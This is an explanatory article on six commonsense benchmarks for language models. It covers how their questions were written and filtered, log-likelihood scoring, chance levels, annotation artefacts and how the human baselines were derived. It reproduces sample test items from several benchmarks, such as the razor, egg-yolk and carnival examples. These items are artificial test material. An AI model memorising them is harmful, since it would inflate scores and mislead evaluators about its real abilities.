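# ReCoRD, HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, StoryCloze and OpenBookQA as a zero-shot test suite for language models

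## The six tests and how a language model takes them

ReCoRD, HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, StoryCloze and OpenBookQA are sets of English questions about news stories, everyday situations and elementary science. Several research groups built them between 2016 and 2019, mostly to test whether a computer program could make the small inferences that people make without noticing, such as that a man who picks up a razor is probably about to shave. Every question comes with a list of possible answers, and the score is the percentage of questions the program answers correctly.

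Most programs now evaluated on these tests are language models, neural networks that learn to predict how a text continues. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues at Meta AI (2021) ran all six tests on a range of models without training them on any of the tasks. They averaged the six percentages into one figure for comparing ordinary networks with mixture-of-experts networks, which send each piece of text through only some of their parameters. Researchers still use some of the tests individually to compare models. In September 2026, Xian's *Shared Global KV with Layer-Specific Local History* compared small models that store earlier text in different ways, partly by their scores on PIQA and HellaSwag.

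### One question from each test

A ReCoRD question gives the opening of a CNN or Daily Mail story and the editors' bullet points, followed by a later sentence from the same story with a name blanked out. The task is to choose the missing name from those in the passage. *ReCoRD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example about a copyright suit. The estate of Randy California, guitarist of the 1960s band Spirit, was suing Led Zeppelin, claiming that "Stairway to Heaven" came from Spirit's "Taurus". The sentence with the blank reports a claim that parts of "Stairway to Heaven" sound almost the same as parts of another piece. The names in the passage include Led Zeppelin, Jimmy Page, Spirit and "Taurus", and the correct answer is "Taurus". The passage mentions an allegation of copying, and the reader has to connect it to the claim that the two pieces sound alike.

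Each HellaSwag question gives an opening from a video caption or a WikiHow how-to article, and the model must choose which of four endings comes next. In one question from *Hella Swag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a bearded man talks to a camera and pulls faces. In the four endings, he picks up a razor and starts shaving; eats on a ladder while still talking; rubs down somebody's face before the scene moves on to a man playing another person's flute; or turns up next to a washer and dryer and scrubs the floor. The first is correct, and a language model wrote the other three. About two thirds of the questions in the commonly used set come from WikiHow. These are longer, with machine-written endings that average 41 tokens (word pieces, described below), compared with 13 for the video captions.

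Each PIQA question gives a practical goal and two proposed solutions. One goal in *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2020) is to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. One solution is to squeeze the bottle, hold it to the yolk and let go. The other is to hold the bottle to the yolk and keep pushing. Only the first creates the suction needed to lift the yolk. The two texts are nearly identical, and in roughly 60% of PIQA questions the solutions differ by an edit of one or two words.

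WinoGrande is based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) replaces the pronoun with a blank and gives two candidate names to fill it. In one example, Robert got up at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ had less time to get ready for school. The answer is Robert, but changing "less" to "more" makes it Samuel. Workers wrote the questions in such pairs so that a program could not get both right just by preferring one name.

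Each StoryCloze question is a four-sentence story, and the task is to pick the fifth sentence from two candidates. In an example from *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016), a couple who have been together for two years go to a carnival, where he wins her stuffed bears and, at the Ferris wheel, goes down on one knee. In one ending he proposes, and in the other he wipes mud off his boot. The second ending is wrong only because of the story before it. The instructions required writers to make both endings realistic when read alone.

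OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions with four options. For example, which of these lets the most heat through: new jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat? The question writers worked from a "book" of 1,326 science facts, which gives the dataset its name. Here the fact is that metal conducts heat, and the solver has to add that steel is a metal. In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) imagined a system that would look up the fact and combine it with common knowledge, but language models normally get the question without the book.

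### Tokens, log-likelihood and prompts

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. The models that Artetxe and colleagues trained have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given any stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next, in this case over about 300 billion tokens of text.

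The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in place. Such products shrink very quickly, so people take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For an answer *a* made of tokens a₁ to aₙ, following a question *q*, the log-likelihood is

log P(a | q) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

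The logarithm of a number between zero and one is negative, so a log-likelihood of −5 is better than one of −11.

The prompt is the text a model is given before the answer, and its contents determine the kind of test. The usual terms come from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). A zero-shot prompt contains the question and no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question, typically between 10 and 100 in the GPT-3 work. Neither changes the model's parameters, whereas fine-tuning does, because it continues the training on a task's own practice questions, often thousands of them, before the test. The paper's zero-shot setting allows an instruction in plain words, but some of the six tests don't include one. A HellaSwag prompt, for example, can simply be the opening of the story, up to the point where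 the ending should begin.

A 2.7-billion-parameter model from Artetxe and colleagues scored 65.9% on HellaSwag zero-shot and 90.0% after fine-tuning. Some of that gain may be real skill at the task and some may be familiarity with patterns in HellaSwag's questions, and it is unclear from the score alone how much comes from each. Brown and colleagues count it as an advantage of zero-shot testing that the model cannot pick up such patterns from practice questions, though it could still have encountered them in its general training text if they are common there.

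The HellaSwag paper uses "zero-shot" in a different sense. Its zero-shot questions are about activities that do not occur in the training questions, and the models tested on them had all been fine-tuned.

### How a text predictor picks an ending

A language model is trained to assign probabilities to text, not to choose among options, so the choice is made outside the model from those probabilities. In an invented question in the style of HellaSwag, for example, the prompt is "A woman fills a kettle and puts it on the stove. She" and there are four endings.

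The evaluation program first joins the prompt to the ending "lights the burner." and runs the model on the whole string. Suppose the model gives "lights" a probability of 0.10 as the next token after the prompt. Given the text before each token, it then gives "the" 0.60, "burner" 0.25 and the full stop 0.50. The product is 0.0075, and the sum of the natural logarithms is −2.30 − 0.51 − 1.39 − 0.69 = −4.89. The program then repeats the process for each of the other endings, starting from the same prompt.

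| Ending | Probability of each token in turn | Product | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| lights the burner. | 0.10, 0.60, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.0075 | −4.89 |
| washes the dog. | 0.02, 0.30, 0.01, 0.40 | 0.000024 | −10.64 |
| paints the kettle. | 0.0005, 0.50, 0.08, 0.40 | 0.000008 | −11.74 |
| drinks the stove. | 0.004, 0.40, 0.0005, 0.50 | 0.0000004 | −14.73 |

The program picks the ending with the highest log-likelihood, compares it with the answer key and records a correct answer. If the model wrote its own continuation, it would produce "lights the burner." fewer than eight times in a thousand, because there are so many other sensible things for the woman to do. The test only requires the right ending to score higher than the other three, and it gives the same credit for a narrow margin as for the wide one here. Each ending goes through the model separately, so the four never appear together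 in its input.

All four endings above have four tokens, but real endings often differ in length. Each extra token adds another negative number to the score, so a plain total works against long answers. For HellaSwag, PIQA and StoryCloze, Artetxe and colleagues therefore ranked the endings by the average per token. The choice of scoring rule can change which answer ranks first. Two of the tests also need adapting because the gap is not always at the end. In ReCoRD, the program puts each name into the blank and scores the result. In WinoGrande, it tries Robert and then Samuel, and checks which name makes the rest of the sentence ("had less time to get ready for school") more probable.

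Scoring answers by their likelihood predates GPT-3. In 2016, Mostafazadeh and colleagues suggested testing a story-writing model on StoryCloze by comparing the log-likelihoods of the two endings. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on ReCoRD with the language models of 2018 and got 16.7% on the development questions, slightly worse than random guessing, so the procedure alone does not guarantee good scores. Two years later, the largest GPT-3 reached 90.2% on the same questions with a similar procedure.

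The question can also be put in a form closer to what a person sees in an exam. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) prints both versions of an OpenBookQA question about which of four things poison can harm: a tree, a robot, a house or a car. In the cloze version, the prompt is the bare question, and the program scores each of the four phrases as above. In the exam version, the prompt lists the options under the letters A to D and ends with "Answer:", and the program compares the probabilities of the four letters.

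Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, call the cloze format "unnatural" but keep it because smaller base models (those trained only to predict text) need it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the OLMo 2 models, reports the higher score from the two formats for most of its multiple-choice tests. A HellaSwag or OpenBookQA score from 2025 may therefore come from a different format than one from 2021, when Artetxe and colleagues scored every option separately.

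### Chance levels and the number of questions

The six tests differ in their number of questions and in their chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. Datasets usually come in a training set, a development (or validation) set for trying things out, and a test set. Artetxe and colleagues followed the GPT-3 paper in scoring models on the development set for four of the tests and on the test set for the other two.

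| Test | Options | Chance level | Set normally scored | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | names in the passage | about 18.4% | development | 10,000 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | development | 10,042 |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | development | 1,838 |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | development | 1,267 |
| StoryCloze | 2 | 50% | test | 1,871 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 25% | test | 500 |

*Model-Generated Pretraining Signals Improves Zero-Shot Generalization of Text-to-Text Transformers* (Gong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) lists the sizes given here for HellaSwag, WinoGrande and StoryCloze in its own evaluation. The StoryCloze size also follows from the original paper, which randomly split 3,742 questions into validation and test sets. Bisk and colleagues give only an approximate size for the PIQA development set, about 2,000.

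ReCoRD has no fixed number of options, so its chance level varies from question to question. If a passage contains four distinct names and one is right, a random guess has a 25% chance of being correct; with twenty names, the chance is 5%. Zhang and colleagues measured the average by guessing at random and got 18.4% on the development questions. They also count 17.5 entities per passage, which would imply a chance level below 6%, but that count most likely includes repeat mentions of the same person or place. The odds depend on the number of distinct entities, which is often small in a short news item. Some questions also accept more than one form of a name, such as "Diego Forlan" and "Forlan", which makes a correct guess more likely.

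Raw percentages from different tests are therefore not comparable. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 125 million parameters, scored 52.0% on WinoGrande and 35.6% on OpenBookQA. The first score is two points above guessing and the second is more than ten, so the lower score is better evidence that the model had learned something. Guessing on all six tests would give an average of about 36%, so a model that averages 50% is only about 14 points above guessing.

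The number of questions in a test limits how small a difference it can detect. For a model that gets about half the answers right, the standard error from the sampling of questions is about 2.2 percentage points on OpenBookQA and 0.5 on HellaSwag. The average gives each test the same weight, so one OpenBookQA question moves it as much as twenty HellaSwag questions. In Xian's comparison, one memory design scored 0.54 points above a control on PIQA, a difference of about ten questions, and 0.03 points below it on HellaSwag. The uncertainty intervals for both differences included zero.

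### Three terms for what can go wrong

A distractor is a wrong answer option. An annotation artefact is an unintended pattern, left by the way people made the questions, that gives away the right answer. For example, while building OpenBookQA, Mihaylov and colleagues found that the right answer was option A in 69% of the questions, so they shuffled the options.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. In 2016 Mostafazadeh and colleagues made a claim about the construct validity of StoryCloze when they called it "safe to say" that any model which does well on the test shows some deeper understanding of stories. The scoring procedure does not guarantee this. It shows only that the model assigned a higher probability to one ending than to the other, which can happen because the model has learned how proposals at carnivals go, or because people who write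 wrong endings tend to write them in a recognisable way.

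## How the questions were written

The source of a wrong answer affects how easy it is to recognise. For StoryCloze, OpenBookQA and PIQA, paid workers wrote both the right and wrong answers. WinoGrande's workers wrote sentences with a blank, and both possible answers are names or nouns from the same sentence. In HellaSwag, a person wrote the right ending for another purpose, and a language model wrote the three wrong ones. A program cut ReCoRD's questions out of news stories, and people only checked them. All six teams hired their workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The teams' own papers are the main record of this work. They cover what the workers did better than what went wrong, because each team mostly checked for the problems it had thought of.

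### One worker writes all the answers

The StoryCloze questions started out as complete stories. Mostafazadeh and colleagues paid 932 workers about 26 cents a story to write 49,255 five-sentence stories. The workers could write about anything, because trial runs with set topics had produced worse stories. The team then picked 13,500 stories at random, removed the last sentence of each and had workers write a right ending and a wrong ending. Each ending had to make sense on its own and involve at least one character from the story. The 282 workers who wrote the endings were paid ten cents a question, and one of them wrote the endings for 1,461 stories.

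The same person wrote both endings of each question, so a program can't find the right one by recognizing the writer. But people also write differently when asked to write something wrong, as *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) showed. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. The wrong endings had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates", and the right endings had more exclamation marks. These differences are small, but a simple classifier that never saw the story, and knew only an ending's length, word sequences and four-character sequences, could label a single ending as right or wrong 64.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When it could compare both endings of a question, it picked the right one 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points behind the best system published by then.

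Mostafazadeh and colleagues had looked for this kind of problem. One of their baselines ignored the story and chose the ending whose main event got more hits on a search engine. It scored 52.0% on the test questions, barely better than guessing. That suggests the wrong endings don't describe especially unusual events, but it doesn't rule out the differences in wording that Schwartz and colleagues found. Two members of the original team later helped collect a new version of the test with a different writing procedure. In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018), the best model on the old questions did worse on the new ones. The 1,871 test questions in Meta AI's average are from the old set.

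Each OpenBookQA worker saw a random science fact from the "book" and had to think of a second, commonly known fact that could be combined with it to reach a new conclusion. The worker turned the conclusion into a question with one right answer and three wrong ones. A program rejected words like "not" and "except" and required the four options to be either all at most three words long or all longer. The worker also had to rewrite any question that either of two simple question-answering programs could solve.

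Mihaylov and colleagues noticed that when question writers start from the right answer, the three wrong answers often resemble each other and look unlike the right one, because good wrong answers are hard to think up. In one question, the options for what magma contains are particles of iron, loads of leaves, soda and Silly Putty. Someone who has never heard of magma could probably guess the answer. A small network trained to pick the odd one out scored about twice chance. Length is also a clue, despite the format check. The right answer is the longest option in 18.6% of the questions and the shortest in only 3.6%, so ruling out the shortest option probably helps a little.

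The book is a selection from WorldTree, a collection of facts for explaining the answers to elementary science questions. Of the 2,287 facts marked as central in WorldTree, Mihaylov and colleagues kept the 1,326 that seemed general enough to apply to several situations. Zero-shot evaluations normally leave the book out, so a model that gets a question wrong may not know the fact or may fail to apply it, and the score doesn't show which. For the systems of 2018, missing knowledge was a large part of the difficulty. The best network without outside facts scored 50.2%. A similar network scored 55.8% when given the fact that the question writer had started from, and 76.9% when also given the writer's second fact. The team read 100 of the training questions and found that 21 didn't need the science fact, such as one that asks what clouds are like on a rainy day (gray).

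A small number of people wrote most of OpenBookQA. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, counted 84 writers for 5,457 of the questions, one of whom wrote 24%. They fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on questions from most of the writers and tested it on questions from five others. They repeated this with five different groups of writers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of the same size. The groups were small (roughly 45 to 130 questions each) and the results varied a lot between runs, but accuracy fell in all five. To test whether these writers' questions were simply harder, Geva and colleagues held out the questions of each of the five most productive writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so BERT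 was learning something about the writer.

This matters most for fine-tuned models, but a zero-shot model can still benefit from habits most question writers share, such as making the wrong answers silly.

For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues first asked workers for any task and tool they could think of. Workers mostly thought of kitchen or garage items, such as forks and hammers. So the team showed each worker a project from Instructables, a website of do-it-yourself guides, and asked for two goals that the project brought to mind. For each goal, the worker wrote a solution that works and a "trick", a similar solution that fails. The team wanted subtle tricks and warned against obvious ones, such as cooking with motor oil.

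In PIQA, as in StoryCloze, one person wrote both answers, but the wrong answer was usually a light edit of the right one, which leaves much less room for a difference in style. Right and wrong solutions both average 21.3 words, and their vocabularies overlap by at least 85% for each of the main word classes. The edit itself could still give the answer away. Some workers made a solution fail by adding a negation or changing a number, and if enough of them did this, a model could learn to reject the solution containing "not". The team later used a model-based filter to remove questions with such patterns.

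Other workers then checked the questions, and the team dropped those on which these workers disagreed. Many of the dropped questions had a correct answer but required specialist knowledge, for example of woodworking terms. PIQA therefore mostly covers practical knowledge that Mechanical Turk workers tend to share.

### Twin sentences

Both answer options in WinoGrande appear in the sentence itself, so nobody had to invent wrong answers. The questions come in pairs called twins, which are nearly identical sentences with different answers. Twins are hard to write, and workers who write them from scratch soon repeat themselves, so Sakaguchi and colleagues added constraints. Each worker had to pick a word from a random WikiHow article and use it in both sentences. The sentences had to be 15 to 30 words long and share at least 70% of their words. Some pairs were about two people of the same gender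 and others about two objects. Workers were paid 40 cents a pair and wrote 77,000 questions.

Three other workers checked each question. A question passed if most of them chose the right answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and it couldn't be solved from the words next to the blank alone. For example, if the sentence ends "because it was going so fast", a race car is a better guess than a school bus regardless of the rest of the sentence. About 53,000 questions, or 68%, passed.

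The checkers looked at questions individually, so they could easily miss a pattern that runs across thousands of them. Sakaguchi and colleagues found one such pattern, in which the writers contrast something positive with something negative. In one pair of sentences, a monkey loves playing with some balls but ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting in the first sentence and dull in the second. Matching the positive adjective to the positive verb, and the negative to the negative, solves both sentences. The team counts this as a flaw, although a person would probably solve the pair in much the same way.

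The team's model-based filter removed questions like these, but it judged each question separately and sometimes removed only one of a pair of twins. About a third of the questions in the filtered set have lost their twin, so they no longer have the safeguard against a model that just favors one name.

### Questions made from existing text

Zhang and colleagues wanted as little human writing in ReCoRD as possible. They collected 170,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, and a program turned the opening of each one into a passage. Any later sentence could become a question if it was at least ten tokens long, shared no three-word sequence with the passage and mentioned only people, places and organisations that the passage had mentioned. The program blanked out one name at a time, producing 770,000 triples of passage, question and accepted answers. The team dropped the 68% that an existing reading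 system could answer, which left 244,000.

ReCoRD has no question writer whose style could reveal the answer, but its method has other weaknesses. Some candidate names don't fit the blank. In one story, a man walks up to a woman on a beach in New Zealand and says "Hello, I'm ____". New Zealand is one of the candidates, and a model can rule it out just by knowing that a person's name usually comes next. Other questions have no single answer. An article about "ambiverts", people who are partly introverted and partly extroverted, mentions two experts, Vanessa Van Edwards and Adam Grant. The question asks which of them gave a piece of advice. The passage doesn't make this clear, and the answer key gives Adam Grant.

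Workers got only about half of the 244,000 questions right. For the training set, the team kept about 100,000 questions that one worker had answered correctly. For the development and test sets, two workers had to answer each question correctly. This removed many of the bad questions, but the team read 100 of the development questions and found that six were still ambiguous. It judged that 75 of the 100 required common sense.

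The right endings in HellaSwag are also existing text, either the next caption in a video description from ActivityNet Captions or the next sentences of a WikiHow article. Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's first GPT model on these sources and used it to generate the wrong endings. Any consistent difference between human and machine writing is therefore a clue to the answer. The team knew about this problem from SWAG, its previous test, for which an older language model had written the wrong endings. A fine-tuned BERT could pick the right SWAG ending about three times in four without seeing the opening. For HellaSwag, the team used a better generator and a filter that replaced the wrong endings that BERT detected most easily.

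Machine-written endings can also make the test harder for a zero-shot model. The usual procedure picks the most probable ending, and a model will tend to give fairly high probability to wrong endings sampled from a similar model. This probably hurts small models most, since stronger models are better at giving low probability to fluent endings that make no sense.

A machine can also write a reasonable ending, leaving the question with two right answers. To prevent this, workers read each opening with six endings, one real and five machine-written, and rated how likely each one was. The team kept the three wrong endings that workers rated least likely, replaced the other two and repeated the process. This mattered most for the video captions, where people at first chose the right ending only 60% of the time, compared with 93.5% for WikiHow. For some videos, workers never rated the real caption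 as likely. The team kept the 25,000 video openings and 45,000 WikiHow openings where workers' ratings best matched the real ending.

### Where the human scores come from

All six papers compare their models with a human score, but they arrived at it in quite different ways.

| Test | Human score | Whose answers it counts |
|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 100% | the checkers who selected the questions |
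| OpenBookQA | 91.7% | five checkers per question, minus a margin of three points |
| PIQA | 94.9% | majority vote of workers who had passed a qualifying test |
| WinoGrande | 94.0% | majority vote of three workers |
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | majority vote of five workers on a sample of 400 questions |
| ReCoRD | 91.3% | one new worker per question |

The scores are for the test questions, except PIQA's, which is for the development set. Zhang and colleagues also report an F1 score of 91.69 for ReCoRD. F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the right one.

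In every case, people answered questions that other people had already approved, which raises the human score a lot. On ReCoRD, workers got about 50% of the questions right before the human checks and 91% afterwards, because the team had removed the questions that people got wrong, whether the questions were bad or just hard.

StoryCloze is the extreme case, because its 100% human score follows directly from how the questions were selected. Three workers rated each story with each of its endings on a scale from −1 to 1. Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept a question only if all three gave the right ending a 1 and the wrong ending a 0, which left 3,742 of the 13,500. Mostafazadeh, Louis and colleagues (2017) nevertheless used that score as the target for programs in a competition on the test.

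OpenBookQA's human accuracy figure has a milder form of the same problem. Five workers answered each question, and the team kept the 5,957 of 8,140 questions that at least four workers got right. It then used the same answers to estimate human accuracy, so no question could score below 80%. A question that a typical worker gets right 60% of the time has about a one in three chance of passing, and if it passes, it counts as at least 80%. To correct for this, Mihaylov and colleagues lowered their estimate by three points, from 94.7% to 91.7%. They also had five new workers answer each of 100 test questions, and these workers scored 91.6%. The correction therefore seems about right, which makes OpenBookQA's figure one of the more believable of the six.

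A majority vote also raises the human score, because it hides individual mistakes. Suppose three people answer each WinoGrande question, each is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The probability that at least two are right is 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or 93.9%, so workers who each score only 85% could produce WinoGrande's 94.0%. By the same calculation, five voters who each score about 82% could produce HellaSwag's 95.6%. People tend to miss the same questions, so the individual scores are probably higher than these estimates, but the papers report only the votes. This effect may partly explain why ReCoRD and OpenBookQA, the two tests that count individual answers, have the lowest human scores.

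The workers were also screened, so they were not a random sample of people. PIQA's voters had scored at least 90% on a qualifying test. During the checks on HellaSwag, the team disqualified workers who tended to prefer the machine-written endings. This is a sensible way to remove careless workers, but it also removes people who honestly disagree with the answer key. HellaSwag's human score is based on only 200 questions from each source, so it is uncertain by about a point either way. It is also unclear how many endings the workers chose between, since the paper's main text describes four and its appendix five.

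These scores are good evidence that most of the questions have an answer that careful people can agree on. They are weaker evidence of how well one person would do, and they don't set an upper limit for a program. Bisk and colleagues looked through the errors on PIQA's development questions and found that some of the answers counted as wrong were correct, although it took a web search to confirm this. They thought it quite reasonable to expect that programs trained on large amounts of web text would eventually beat the human score.

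## How models were used to filter out easy questions

Human checks catch questions that people can't answer, but not questions that a program answers for the wrong reason, for example because the writers had a recognisable habit. Four of the six teams therefore also used a model as a filter. They trained it on some of the questions, had it answer the rest, and removed or replaced the ones it answered easily. The reasoning was that models of 2018 and 2019 had little common sense, so a question that such a model could answer after some training probably contained a giveaway. That is reasonable for a large batch of questions but much less so for any single one, since some questions are just easy.

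StoryCloze had no filter of this sort, and OpenBookQA had only the two simple programs that its writers had to beat.

### ReCoRD: one attempt per question

Zhang and colleagues filtered ReCoRD with Stochastic Answer Networks (SAN), a 2018 system that finds the answer to a question in a passage. Such systems mostly matched the question to a similarly worded sentence in the passage, and the team wanted to drop every question that this method could solve.

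Testing SAN on questions it had been trained on would not have shown which were easy, so the team used five-fold cross-validation. They split the 770,000 triples of passage, question and answers into five parts, trained SAN on four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this from scratch with each of the other parts held out, so that SAN answered every triple without having trained on it. SAN got 68% right, and the team removed those. The filter seems to have worked, since only three of the 100 final development questions the team read could be answered just by recognising a simple rephrasing.

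SAN got only one attempt at each question, though, and a single miss is a noisy measure of difficulty. It scored 0% on the 244,000 surviving triples because the team kept only the ones it got wrong. After retraining on the finished training set, it answered 39.8% of the test questions correctly. Part of that gain came from the new training questions, and part from human checks that had removed many questions with no clear answer. Even so, SAN could answer many questions that it had missed the first time.

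Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the filter had hurt SAN more than other systems. SAN scored 39.8%, close to the 38.5% of DocQA and the 36.5% of QANet, two other reading systems of the time, and they concluded that the surviving questions were hard for all three. The comparison would be stronger with scores on the unfiltered questions, since SAN may have started out well ahead. One result hinted that the filter had also hurt systems similar to SAN. QANet, whose design differs from SAN's, did better than DocQA on rephrased questions, and the team suspected that this was because DocQA's design resembles SAN's. But this result came from the sample of 100 questions, only three of which were rephrased.

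Keeping the questions a model fails also raises the share of flawed ones, because a good model will usually disagree with a wrong answer key. If SAN failed on every flawed triple in the original 770,000, dropping 68% of the total would have roughly tripled the flawed share. This may partly explain why workers got only about half of the surviving questions right. For this reason, *CoverBench* (2024), a test of whether models can check a claim against documents, did not select claims that models got wrong with the documents in view. It kept claims that models got wrong without seeing the documents, where a mistake is not evidence that the label is wrong, and claims on which two models disagreed.

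### SWAG and its collapse

HellaSwag's filter came from its predecessor, *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a set of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video, each with four possible endings. The right ending usually came from a real caption. To produce the wrong ones, an LSTM, a type of neural network that was common in language models before the current designs, generated 1,023 endings for each opening, and the filter chose among them.

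The team wanted a set of questions that a model could not learn to answer from other questions of the same kind. They wrote this as an average error over a dataset *D* of *N* questions:

I(D, f) = (1/N) × Σᵢ L(f trained on D without question i, tested on question i)

Here *f* is the model and *L* is its loss, a measure of how wrong it is. The higher the average, the less the model gains from practice. Nobody can search every combination of wrong endings for the highest value, so the team approached it by swapping endings a few at a time:

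1. Give each opening nine of its 1,023 machine-written endings.
2. Split the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and train the filter model to tell the real ending from the machine-written ones.
3. For each opening in the 20%, find the wrong endings that the model scores below the real one. Replace two of them with unused endings that it scores higher.
4. Split the questions again, train a new model, and repeat until accuracy stops falling.

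SWAG's filter used four small models that relied only on style. The first used the text's length and the probability an LSTM gave it. The second averaged the word vectors, and the third looked at runs of two to five words. The fourth was given only the 100 most common words, with every other word replaced by its part of speech. Their combined accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance during filtering. Accuracy dropped a lot only after the team added the other three models to the first.

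People scored 88% on the finished questions and the best models under 60%. Within months, BERT reached 86.7%.

In 2019, Zellers and colleagues investigated why BERT did so well. It beat the previous best result after training on only 64 questions, though it needed more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. Scrambling the words of each ending lowered its accuracy by less than ten points, and it still did well when the opening was removed. The researchers thought BERT had quickly learned to spot machine-written text, and they called such models "rapid surface learners".

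HellaSwag then tested whether a better filter would have kept SWAG difficult. It replaced the four small models with BERT-Large, the bigger of BERT's two main versions, and ran the filter again on the same LSTM's endings. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however many endings were swapped. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, its accuracy fell below 30%, where chance is 25%. The LSTM had apparently produced too few endings that BERT couldn't recognise as machine-written, and a filter can only choose from the endings it is given.

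### HellaSwag

HellaSwag used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them, following the same procedure as SWAG. In each round, the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of BERT on 80% of the questions. They kept nine candidate wrong endings per opening for the video captions but only five for WikiHow, because GPT produced fewer good ones at that length. In some rounds BERT learned nothing and scored about 25%, so the team did not replace any endings in those rounds. They also had GPT sample its endings at random rather than search for the most probable text, since a search favours common words and would have made the generated endings easy to spot.

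Before filtering, BERT scored 70–90% on the WikiHow questions. Filtering brought this down to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two and 50% with three, because a longer ending gives the model writing it more chances to make a detectable mistake. People also notice those mistakes, so one-sentence endings would probably have been harder for them too. HellaSwag uses two-sentence endings, which were easy for people but still hard for BERT.

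The final HellaSwag test is easier for BERT than the filtering runs suggest. BERT scored 25.5% on the video questions just after filtering, but 51.7% on the final test set. In between, machine-written endings that human checkers found realistic were replaced, and many of these had probably fooled BERT too. BERT was also trained for longer on the final version. On WikiHow, where the human checks changed less, its score rose only from 41.1% to 45.0%.

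The team then fine-tuned BERT on each test and ran it on the other. A BERT trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, about 12 points lower than one trained on HellaSwag itself. It scored 28% on the WikiHow questions alone, close to guessing. Zellers and colleagues concluded that solving SWAG had hardly required general common sense. But WikiHow is very different from video captions, so the change of subject may explain some of the drop. A BERT trained on HellaSwag scored 69% on SWAG's film descriptions without training on them. This suggests it had learned something that carries over, though SWAG's wrong endings are also easier to spot.

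Zellers and colleagues also tried to predict how difficult HellaSwag would be for future models. They made new versions of the WikiHow questions with weaker filters and tested BERT-Large on them. Filtering with SWAG's four small models barely lowered BERT-Large's score. BERT-Large has three times as many parameters as BERT-Base, but it scored only 63% on questions filtered by BERT-Base, compared with about 40% on questions it had filtered itself. They took the 63% as a sign that a larger model alone would not solve the task. They estimated that, without better methods or hardware, a model would need about a billion hours of training on one graphics card to match human accuracy.

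The same experiment can also be taken as a warning, since tripling the model's size raised the score by more than 20 points. By the end of 2021, the 2.7-billion-parameter model from Artetxe and colleagues, about eight times the size of BERT-Large, scored 90.0% after fine-tuning.

### AFLite

Swapping endings only works if there is a supply of spare ones, and it requires training a large model in every round. Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted a cheaper method for WinoGrande, which has no spare answers to swap in. Their filter, AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering"), drops whole questions instead, and it runs the large model over them only once. That model was RoBERTa, a 2019 version of BERT trained on more text. The steps were:

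1. Take 6,000 of the 53,000 questions that passed the human checks. Fine-tune RoBERTa on them, and then discard them.
2. Run the tuned RoBERTa on the other 47,000 questions and store its embedding of each one, a long list of numbers that represents the question.
3. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to predict from the embedding whether the answer is option 1 or option 2. Have it predict the answers to all the other questions. Do this 64 times, with a new random 10,000 each time.
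4. Score each question by the share of its predictions that were right.
5. Remove the 500 highest-scoring questions, as long as they score at least 0.75. Go back to step 3 with the questions that are left.
6. Stop when fewer than 500 questions reach 0.75 or when only 10,000 remain.

In the first round, each classifier trains on 10,000 of the 47,000 questions, so it has a 37/47, or 79%, chance of leaving out any given question. Over 64 classifiers, that gives each question about 50 predictions. If 40 are right, the question scores 0.80 and becomes removable, but if only 37 are right, it scores 0.74 and stays. A question that scores 0.80 still survives the round if 500 others score higher, but the next round scores it again.

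Removing almost 35,000 questions in batches of 500 takes at least 70 rounds, or about 4,500 classifiers, each quick to train. The scores also become less precise as questions are removed. When only 12,500 questions are left, each classifier holds out a fifth of them, so each question gets about 13 predictions instead of 50, and one lucky prediction can decide whether it stays.

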